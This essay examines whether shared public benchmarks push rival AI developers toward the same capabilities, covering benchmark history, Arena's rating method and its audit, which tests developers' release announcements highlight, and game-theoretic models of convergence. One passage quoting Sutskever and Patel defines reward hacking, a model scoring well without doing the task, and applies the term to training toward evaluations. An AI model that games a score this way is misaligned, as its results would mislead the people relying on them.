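# How public benchmarks lead competing AI developers toward the same capabilities

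## What public benchmarks are and what is claimed about them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. Developers here are organisations that train their own large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They publish scores on many of the same benchmarks when they release a new model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development as well as measuring it, because developers train and adjust their models with the scores in mind. Rivals that focus on the same scores may therefore build the same abilities at about the same time. Whether they do is hard to establish, since competing companies have many other reasons to develop similar abilities.

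The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, is also used as an AI benchmark because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can mark. The first problem of a 2025 paper is to find the sum of all whole-number bases *b* greater than 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base *b*, these equal *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. The second equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, so *b* + 7 must divide 56, which leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49. The answer is 70, and a model that gives 70 gets the point regardless of its working.

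SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, consists of 500 repair jobs from real open-source software. One concerns Astropy, a code library for astronomers. A user had reported that a function gave wrong results when one compound mathematical model was nested inside another. The AI model receives the user's report and the unrepaired code, which it has to edit. A scoring program then runs checks that failed until Astropy's programmers fixed the fault, along with checks that passed all along and must still pass. The programmers' fix changed a single line, so most of the difficulty lies in finding that line. People in the field call this kind of work agentic coding because the model takes many steps with tools, such as opening files, running programs and reading errors, before it finishes.

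A program that can grade answers can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make correct attempts more likely. A program can check both the AIME problem and the Astropy repair without a human judge, so a developer that wants a higher score can collect thousands of similar problems and train on them, which is called training on the test task. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the benchmark's own questions or answers, and it can raise a score without any gain in skill.

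A model takes a benchmark through a harness, the software that supplies its tools and memory and controls when it can try again. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of interactive puzzles in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. It still scored 96.7% with the second harness when reasoning effort was switched off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested with the first harness. OpenAI had already complained about that harness in July, in *How enabling two settings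 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Anyone using published scores to date a jump in ability therefore has to check that the harness stayed the same.

### Ratings from votes

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, by benchmark scores or by users' votes. The best-known ranking by votes is Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

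Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for paired comparisons, to turn votes into a ranking. Each AI model gets one number, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. A program finds the numbers that make the actual votes most probable. Arena used to publish Elo scores, which are borrowed from chess. Chiang and colleagues explain that it dropped them because Bradley-Terry numbers are better for statistical estimation. People still often call the results Elo ratings.

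On the Elo scale, a model that leads another by Δ points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), counting a tie as half a win. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) gives this formula for its ratings, which are based on about 1.8 million such contests. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, after 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Anthropic's best entry, Claude Opus 5.5, had 1,507. If Arena uses the same scale, the 20-point gap gives Google's model an expected score of 0.529, or about 53 wins in 100 contests against Anthropic's. Even the model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind the leader, would win about 45 in 100 against it. Gaps this small can fall within statistical error, so Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the range of places that a model could plausibly hold.

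### Shared tests before chatbots

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove cut as a reference point for measuring heights. In computing, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024), it first referred to hardware tests that helped buyers choose between machines. Shared test data for machine learning began in the early 1960s with Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T.

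Several American laboratories were then trying to make computers read handwriting, and each had tested its method only on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman and his colleague Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One published method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters, was only 19.6% accurate on the new data. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for duplication and shipping. He said openly that the set was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard, but it became the standard anyway because it was available.

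The US government made the practice systematic. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had become wary of funding AI after researchers in the 1960s and 1970s promised far more than they delivered. Its programme manager Charles Wayne revived the funding in 1986 with what became known as the common task framework. Each project had a precisely defined task, shared data and a numerical measure of success, and a neutral body, the US standards institute NIST, ran the evaluation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives equal credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM, who had been developing the idea for speech recognition and translation since the mid-1980s. Some researchers hated the framework, including one who compared its constant tests to being back in first grade.

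Under the framework, researchers began to score their systems every hour on data they had set aside and to improve them in small steps, which the field calls hill climbing. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding, which suggests that a shared test can attract researchers on its own. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the framework also helped move AI research away from symbolic methods, in which people write the rules, and towards machine learning. If so, shared tests helped redirect a whole field. But DARPA both chose the tests and paid for much of the research, and the history does not show how much each contributed to the shift.

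From the late 1980s, graduate student David Aha's repository at the University of California, Irvine, gave anyone with a network connection access to ready-made datasets. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), what was new was reusing these datasets as benchmarks, by fitting methods to one part of the data and ranking them by their results on the rest. Competitions followed, including the million-dollar Netflix Prize of 2006. The most influential was the ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010 and in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. All entrants trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images and were scored on the same hidden test set.

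*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates in the ImageNet contest, counting an answer as wrong when the correct label was missing from a program's five best guesses. The rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won. It fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest. ImageNet had reached saturation, the point at which top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates models. Every winner from 2012 onwards was a deep neural network. The contest made AlexNet's advantage impossible to ignore, but this may not fully explain why later winners used the same method, since it also worked on problems unrelated to ImageNet and its inventors published it.

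### Three claims that people run together

People who worry or hope that benchmarks steer the AI industry usually have several claims in mind at once. One is that developers direct effort at the same public tests in the same period (common targeting). Another is that several developers make a large gain on one capability within a few months of each other (a synchronised jump). The last is that developers' research directions, meaning the methods and problems on which they spend their research effort, are becoming alike.

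None of the three implies the others. Two developers can aim at the same mathematics test and reach a high score two years apart. Two others with no test in common can improve at the same time because both received a new generation of chips. Developers can also use very different methods on one benchmark, as the early entrants to ImageNet did, or nearly identical methods for different products.

Even common targeting, the most modest of the three, takes some work to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks that 11 large AI builders highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025, so builders had plenty of room to choose different ones. Some tests do recur. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, among the benchmarks for releases by DeepSeek, OpenAI,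 Anthropic and Google DeepMind between August 2025 and February 2026. But running an old exam and reporting the result takes little effort, and a developer may do it out of habit, without targeting it. More direct assertions tend to come from interested parties. For example, LMArena, the company behind Arena, has told its users that their votes already change how models are trained and what developers improve next.

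There is a further trap in the word "converge". A developer's performance level is how strong its best model is overall. Its capability profile is the pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses, whatever the overall level. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, keep the two apart in their mathematical model of developers competing for rank, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose that two developers take one mathematics test and one coding test in successive years:

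| | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, first year | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Developer B, first year | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Developer A, second year | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Developer B, second year | 30 | 60 | 45 |

B trailed A by 15 points on average and has now caught up. Yet A is still twice as good at mathematics as at coding, and B is the reverse, so a customer with a coding problem would still have good reason to prefer B. Raman and colleagues measure how similar two profiles are by cosine similarity, which treats each developer's scores as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions but not their lengths. It equals 1 when two developers have their strengths in the same proportions and 0 when they have no strength in common. Here it is 0.8 in both years, because the profiles did not change as average performance converged.

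Developers can also have the same capability profile at different performance levels. A developer that scores 60 in mathematics and 30 in coding has exactly the same profile as one that scores 40 and 20, since both score twice as high in mathematics as in coding, but its scores are 50% higher. Monoculture, a state in which developers' capability profiles are nearly the same, can therefore occur even when first place is far ahead of second. Gaps in performance level can also narrow (crowding) while the models still differ widely in what they are good at.

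Most published rankings show only how models compare in level. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a database called *Models*, whose capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number. In September 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's scored 164. The two models were released two days apart, and their close scores don't show whether they are strong at the same things. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested how well a plain average of scores predicts a model's level and profile, using 14 benchmarks and 605 model configurations. The average scored 0.878 at predicting level on a benchmark left out of it, but only 0.046 at predicting profile, where a more elaborate method scored 0.483.

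### Other reasons for staying in step

Suppose that several developers do improve at the same things in the same months. Shared benchmarks are one possible cause, and there are at least six others:

- Developers with similar budgets buy similar amounts of computing power, often from the same chip makers, so their largest training runs grow at a similar pace.
- When one developer publishes a method, or releases a model that others can study, its rivals can copy the advance within months.
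- A handful of data suppliers sell problems, expert answers and practice environments to several developers at once.
- Researchers who change employers take with them the knowledge of what worked and what failed.
- Customers pay for help with programming whoever provides it, so every developer would work on coding even if nobody had ever built a coding benchmark.
- One general ability may lift every score, in which case a developer that makes its models better overall will also gain on tests it never aimed at.

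These causes can operate together, and a benchmark can work through them. For instance, a data supplier may write problems that resemble a popular test because its customers order them. But the causes have different effects. General ability should raise scores on obscure tests as well as famous ones, whereas targeting should raise scores on the famous ones more. Customer demand should improve coding in paid work, including work that no public test covers. The effect of computing power is harder to distinguish, because computing power grows for all developers at once and could explain almost any simultaneous gain.

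The answer matters most for automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. This work relies heavily on programming and mathematics, which public benchmarks cover well. If common tests lead developers to make sharp gains in those skills at the same time, several may reach automated research within months of one another, and none would have much time for caution before a rival caught up. If developers gain the skills at different times, the first could use its own systems to speed up its next round of research and widen a small lead, which would give one organisation a great deal of power. A tie on an overall index does not settle which outcome is more likely, because a developer that is stronger in the skills research needs could automate it well before a rival with the same average score.

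## What developers report and aim at: announcements, internal documents and leaderboard audits

Developers rarely publish their training plans, but most of them announce new models with a table of scores. Baack and colleagues collected these announcements from all of 2025 for 11 developers, chosen by their standing on Arena and their place in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and seven are American or European. The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark they found in the announcements of 139 model releases. They classified each benchmark by what its makers claim it measures, because the developers' own labels were too inconsistent to use. Only 53.7% of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, presented it as a coding test. Some developers listed it under reasoning,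 and xAI changed its label from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence".

### Many tests, few in common

Developers can target the same benchmarks even when most benchmarks are reported by only one developer. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of a single developer, and 89 (38.5%) in a single release. But these percentages give a test that one company mentioned once the same weight as AIME 2025, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. If 11 developers each reported the same five tests, plus 14 that nobody else used, 97% of the 159 benchmarks would have only one user, yet all 11 developers would be competing on the same five tests.

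The real figures are less extreme but follow the same pattern. The 146 benchmarks used by only one developer average about 13 per developer. The paper's breakdown implies that 17 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of six or more of the 11 developers. Use falls off quickly even within this group. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16%.

To rank benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues multiply the number of developers that mention a test by the number of releases that mention it, and take the square root. A test that one developer mentions in 25 releases scores √(1 × 25) = 5. If nine developers mention it in 25 releases between them, it scores √(9 × 25) = 15. A company that releases dozens of models therefore can't easily push its favourite test up the list by repetition. These are the nine most popular benchmarks, with their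 ranks among all 11 developers and among the Western and Chinese ones separately:

| Benchmark | Tasks | All | Western | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard questions in chemistry, physics and biology | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 5 | 4 | 4 |
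| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, 41% of them mathematics | 9 | 12 | 8 |

AIME and SWE-bench Verified rank equally high among Western and Chinese developers, but MMMU ranks second in the West and thirtieth in China. That gap may only mean that Chinese developers released fewer models that can read images. LiveCodeBench ranks first among open-weight models, which anyone can download, and fourteenth among closed ones. Any common targeting is stronger within some groups of developers than across the whole industry.

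Mathematics looks dominant in this list, though less so than the paper's headline figure suggests. Baack and colleagues report that 41.7% of the top 15 benchmarks evaluate mathematics, but that figure is a share of subject labels. The 15 benchmarks have 24 labels between them, and ten of those are mathematics. One of the ten belongs to GPQA Diamond, whose questions are on chemistry, physics and biology by the researchers' own breakdown. Only four of the 15 benchmarks are purely mathematical: the two AIME papers, the student contest HMMT 2025, and the older MATH collection. Another three are coding tests, so two subjects still account for seven of the 15. A program can easily mark answers in both, so developers may have settled on them for convenience as much as rivalry.

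### How quickly tests spread

Developers adopt new benchmarks quickly. About 72% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were no more than three years old, and 28% of the total came out that year. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, was the ninth most popular benchmark of the year. Baack and colleagues describe SWE-bench Verified as by far the most widely adopted new test of 2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2024, so its rise was slower than they imply.

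SWE-bench Verified also shows how one developer's test can become a regular part of its rivals' announcements. OpenAI prepared it, and it ranks fifth among both Western and Chinese developers. Baack and colleagues count 36 benchmarks that developers wrote, wholly or partly, and then used on their own models, more than half of them from 2025. A developer that writes a popular test has some influence over which skills everyone compares, although its rivals can ignore the test.

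Known faults in a benchmark seem to do little to discourage developers from using it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published evidence. More than 60% of the mentions of the test came after this review. The review appeared around the middle of the test's first year, so steady use would have put about half the mentions after it, and the criticism didn't slow adoption. One reason to keep reporting scores on a faulty test is that competitors have already published theirs.

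The skills tested also changed during the year. Tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning appeared in a falling share of announcements, while tests of tool use and planning appeared in more. All 12 planning benchmarks in the collection date from 2025. This pattern could reflect a shift to a common target, but it could also reflect several companies starting to sell agents to the same kinds of customer and wanting scores to advertise.

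Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, measured institutions' influence over 248 benchmarks in a public registry. They weighted each benchmark by log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars), where stars are programmers' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, and divided the weight equally among the institutions behind it. Influence was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one institution has everything. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks. Because of the logarithm, 10,000 citations count for only a third more than 1,000, so a few famous benchmarks can't explain the inequality alone. Institutions that put their names to many benchmarks probably account for much of it.

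The result is consistent with a field of many benchmarks in which a few get most of the attention. But citations and stars measure attention from researchers and programmers, and a developer can train towards a test that few academics cite. The institutional data are also rough, because Cebrian and colleagues asked an AI model for each author's affiliation and didn't merge different names for the same institution.

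Release announcements have a similar weakness as evidence of aims. They are advertisements, and they omit at least one class of things that developers measure. None of the 231 highlighted benchmarks deals with safety. Developers usually report their safety tests in the longer technical documents they publish alongside the announcements, and Baack and colleagues left those documents out. Announcements can also overstate how much a benchmark matters to a developer, which may report a familiar score out of habit while its researchers work towards a private test.

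### From public test to training target

Finding out whether developers aim at a test requires looking at what they do before the announcement. A developer that wants a better score on a public benchmark can make it a goal, build similar tasks, train on them with automatic checks, pick the version of the model that scores best, tune the harness, and decide how to present the result. Some of these steps are better documented in public than others.

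Developers usually choose their goals in private. Kay, in *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*, reports that Elon Musk's AI company brought in outside help to try to catch up with Anthropic in coding. A company can pursue that goal without looking at a public benchmark, for example by asking programmers which model they prefer or by learning directly from the rival's product. xAI reportedly trained its coding models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude for months, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. Wanting to match a competitor's skill is a different aim from wanting to beat its benchmark score, even if success at either could produce the same benchmark results.

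Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, gave better testimony on building similar tasks in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that in the early phase of training, developers use all the text they can get, so they don't have to choose. They do have to choose in reinforcement learning, because somebody has to build each practice environment, meaning a set of tasks and a way to score them. He had heard that every company has teams that do this. He thought that staff want good scores on release day and so inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals" (evaluations).

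Sutskever tried to explain why models do well on hard tests but make silly mistakes in ordinary use. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and contrasted that student with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Patel suggested that the researchers were the ones "reward hacking", a term that normally describes a model earning a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

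If Sutskever is right, developers that draw on the same benchmarks will make their models good at the same narrow tasks, and the gains will carry over poorly to related tasks. But he presented this as a possible explanation, part of it was hearsay, and he named no benchmark or developer. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that by then he ran a competing company, Safe Superintelligence.

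Once the tasks exist, the developer can train a model on them and check the results automatically. It doesn't always have to write the tasks, since some benchmarks come with practice material, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles on which OpenAI trained o3. Such training has grown quickly. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That gave xAI far more capacity to train for particular tests, but the figure doesn't show which tasks it used.

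Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model, each slightly better at different things, and must pick one to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a clear lead on a public leaderboard can tip the decision. Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a developer fitting a version to a leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta customised a version to appeal to human voters and entered it on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, and added the downloadable version of the model to the ranking as a separate entry.

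Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for a public leaderboard but released a different version for download. In a case like this, two developers who aim at the same leaderboard can get closer published scores without their products becoming more alike.

Harness tuning is easier to see when a developer publicizes it, as OpenAI did in its July post on ARC-AGI-3. It requires no new training, so a score can jump long after the developer has finished the model.

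When xAI launched Grok 3 in early 2025, its chart showed two versions of the model beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025. OpenAI employees quickly objected that the chart left out their model's "cons@64" score (*Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks*, 2025). Under cons@64, a model tries each problem 64 times and submits its most frequent answer, which usually raises its score a good deal. The dispute shows that both companies were closely watching the same mathematics test, though it doesn't establish that either had trained for it.

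### The audit of Arena

Outsiders can observe the selection step more closely on Arena, where they can sample contests and find models that nobody has announced. Singh and colleagues collected some 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and repeatedly asked the anonymous models who had made them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The group became suspicious when Arena seemed to show one of those models to voters less often than its competitors. Their whole study draws on about two million contests and covers 243 models from 42 providers.

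In March, just before Meta released Llama 4, the study found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 during the three months studied, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their developers. The study period also coincided with Meta's busiest testing, and a company with no launch that spring could have tested just as heavily at another time.

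Testing many versions and publishing only the best one raises the expected score even if the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on which voters turn up and what they ask, so the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. The main dispute was over how much this matters. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, saying in one place that 10 versions add about 100 points and in another that 20 versions add about 50. The operators replied in Arena's *Our response* that the simulation just draws random numbers with an arbitrary spread. They estimate that a developer gains about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

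The two sides make different assumptions about how much the versions differ. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 versions should score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. The best of 50 should score about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so Arena's 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5, roughly what chance alone would produce with 3,000 votes. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, confirms that they simulated identical submissions. Real submissions differ, which would make the spread wider, but then part of the gain is genuine because the developer has found the version that voters like best.

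Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, as one would expect. The margins for the second pair also overlap slightly. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places when scores are close, but it is too small to show how much Meta or Google gained.

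Both sides agree that developers use the votes to decide which version to release, and this says more about what developers aim at than the size of the lucky bonus does. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators said it was a good thing if testing before release helped models fit the preferences of millions of people. In an early reply, they also stressed that they publish a score only for the version a company releases. Willison found this disappointing. He argued that if a company can submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the winner, the site gives it a strong incentive to play to the ranking and hides how its other attempts did. Whether or not the practice is fair, several large developers were testing candidates with the same voters before choosing which to release.

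#### Who gets the voters' questions

Contests also give developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every question users ask it. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data. Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, while the maximum for a model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users enjoy the site more that way.

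Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena said their paper gave open models' share as just 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. This looks like a misunderstanding, because the low figure, which is 8.9% in the paper, covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's count.

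Arena data is useful to developers because users repeat their questions. About 7.3% of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To measure what a developer could gain from the data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material, with 0%, 30% and 70% of it taken from Arena. An OpenAI model then judged each copy's answers against those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. Training on Arena data thus made the model much better at Arena-style questions, but it did not improve results on the general exam MMLU, where the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

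Arena objected that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge isn't the same as live voting. That is a fair objection to any claim about how many places a developer would climb, but a weaker one to the narrower finding that a developer can train for this audience without improving in general. That finding comes from one small model, though. Singh and colleagues had no evidence that Google or OpenAI trained on the data those companies received, but thought it likely given the stakes.

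#### What changed, and what the rankings can date

Arena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to state that every provider may test several versions before release, and to mark the models that it retires. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. Waiting for new votes removes much of the luck from the score. In its reply, Arena didn't take up the paper's most important recommendations, a fixed limit on private versions and publication of every score. Since September 2025, it has kept a public log of changes to its methods, according to its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025).

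The audit also bears on synchronised jumps. An experimental Google model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024. An OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. The following March, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both reached first place on the same day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have developed a new model within a week, and suspect that it was testing several at once. Companies may also hold back a finished model until a rival releases one. In either case, the dates on which developers take the lead partly reflect when they choose to show their models, so treating them as dates of technical progress overstates how synchronised that progress was.

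A gap on Arena between this year's model and one from two years ago can also come partly from a change in what people ask. Questions in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a retired model keeps the score it earned on the old mix. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had practically stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through, as the tasks shifted, changed the order of all four.

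## What models of competition predict

Developers watch the same rankings and sometimes tune their models for them, but their models can still develop different strengths. A developer that wants to win more comparisons can repair a weakness or build on a strength, and the better choice depends on its costs and on what its rivals do. Several researchers have analysed this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They reach different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about what developers are rewarded for.

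### A contest over several skills

Raman and colleagues describe a contest in which each developer spreads a costly investment over several kinds of work. A production function, which can differ between developers, turns the investment into capability in each skill. All developers choose at the same time, and developer *i* tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

*u*ᵢ = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σⱼ Σₖ *w*ₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − *c*(*X*ᵢ)

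- θᵢₖ is developer *i*'s capability in skill *k*, and θⱼₖ is the capability of a rival *j* in the same skill. Only the difference between them counts, as in Arena's ratings.
- σ turns that difference into the chance that *i* wins a comparison. A common choice is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which gives 1/2 when two developers are level and approaches 1 as the lead grows.
- *w*ₖ is the weight of skill *k* in the evaluation. The weights add up to 1 and are the same for every developer.
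- The two sums run over all rivals and all skills. Dividing by *N* − 1, the number of rivals, gives an average win rate between 0 and 1.
- *c*(*X*ᵢ) is the cost of the developer's total investment *X*ᵢ.

The shared benchmark enters this formula only through the weights, which could just as well describe what customers want. Raman and colleagues say the theory applies even if developers don't literally aim at a public leaderboard. That makes the theory more general, but it also means it can't separate the effect of sharing a test from the effect of sharing customers.

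The predictions concern a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Two developers with identical production functions face the same problem, and the contest has an equilibrium in which they make the same choices and end up with the same capability profile. If the equilibrium is stable, developers with nearly identical production functions end up with nearly the same profile. The cosine similarity of their profiles can then fall below 1 by at most an amount roughly proportional to the square of the difference between their production functions, so a difference ten times smaller allows a shortfall about a hundred times smaller.

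Many of the other reasons that developers' capabilities stay similar belong in the production functions, which describe how each developer turns money into skills. Developers that buy the same chips, hire from each other and order practice problems from the same suppliers will have similar production functions. In this theory, shared benchmarks determine which skills are rewarded, and similar inputs lead developers to respond to those rewards alike.

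#### When specialisation survives

A developer has a comparative advantage in a skill if it is relatively better than its rivals at turning investment into that skill. Raman and colleagues show with a small example that such an advantage can lead two developers to invest in entirely different skills, even when everyone scores them by the same rule.

The example has two skills, say mathematics and coding, each with a weight of 1/2. Capability equals productivity × log(1 + investment), so each extra unit of investment adds less than the one before. Developer A has a productivity of 1 in mathematics and 1/4 in coding, and B has the reverse. A unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests 1 in the skill where it is more productive and nothing in the other.

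A has no reason to move because the marginal return on its investment in mathematics equals the marginal cost. A's capability in mathematics is log 2 and B's is 0, so A wins 2/3 of their mathematics comparisons, where the logistic curve has a slope of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. A's capability rises at a rate of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 per unit of investment. Multiplying the weight, the slope and this rate gives a marginal return of 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18, which is also the cost per unit.

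In coding, A wins only 1/3 of the comparisons, and the slope is again 2/9. The first bit of investment would raise A's capability at a rate of 1/4, so it would earn 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, half its cost. A therefore doesn't invest in coding. By the same reasoning, B invests only in coding, so the cosine similarity of their profiles is 0.

The paper stops there, but its formulas also show how large the advantage has to be. If *p* is a developer's productivity in its weak skill, the first bit of investment in that skill earns *p*/9. This exceeds the cost of 1/18 as soon as *p* is greater than 1/2, and full specialisation then breaks down. Only the first row below comes from the paper, and the others are further arithmetic with the same formulas:

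| Productivity in weak skill | Investment in strong skill | Investment in weak skill | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

In the last row, the developers are equally productive in both skills. They reach the same level in each, so the slope is 1/4, and each developer invests 1.25 in each skill, the point at which 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/(1 + investment) equals 1/18. Head-on competition raises each developer's total investment from 1 to 2.5 without improving its win rate, which is one half in every row.

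Here a developer ignores its weaker skill only if it is at least twice as productive in the other. Nobody outside the companies knows whether real differences are that large, because developers don't publish how much effort a given gain took. Still, the table suggests that partial specialisation is more likely, with every developer working on every important skill and keeping some of its original strengths.

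#### The same profile by different routes

Similar production functions are enough to produce monoculture, but it can also arise without them. In another of the paper's examples, each kind of investment raises both skills, but by different amounts. Suppose, for example, that a developer can spend on expert-written answers or on automated practice, and that coding carries 65% of the weight. Developer A gets most of its coding ability from automated practice, and Developer B from expert answers.

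Developer A spends its whole budget on practice, and developer B spends its on expert answers. A ends up with capabilities of about 0.022 in mathematics and 0.326 in coding, and B with 0.021 and 0.292. Both are 14 or 15 times as strong in coding as in mathematics, and the cosine similarity between their capabilities is 0.99999. More generally, Raman and colleagues prove that monoculture can occur exactly when every developer finds the same mix of skills worth producing, regardless of how it produces them.

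The evaluation's shared weights help make A and B similar in this example. If the two skills counted equally and the production functions stayed the same, B would divide its investment evenly between the two inputs and A would move a little of its own into expert answers. Their similarity would then fall to about 0.89, by a calculation that is not in the paper.

In the example, A and B have almost the same capability profile, even though they spend their entire budgets on different lines of research. An outsider who saw only their scores could easily conclude that they were doing the same research.

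### Catching up

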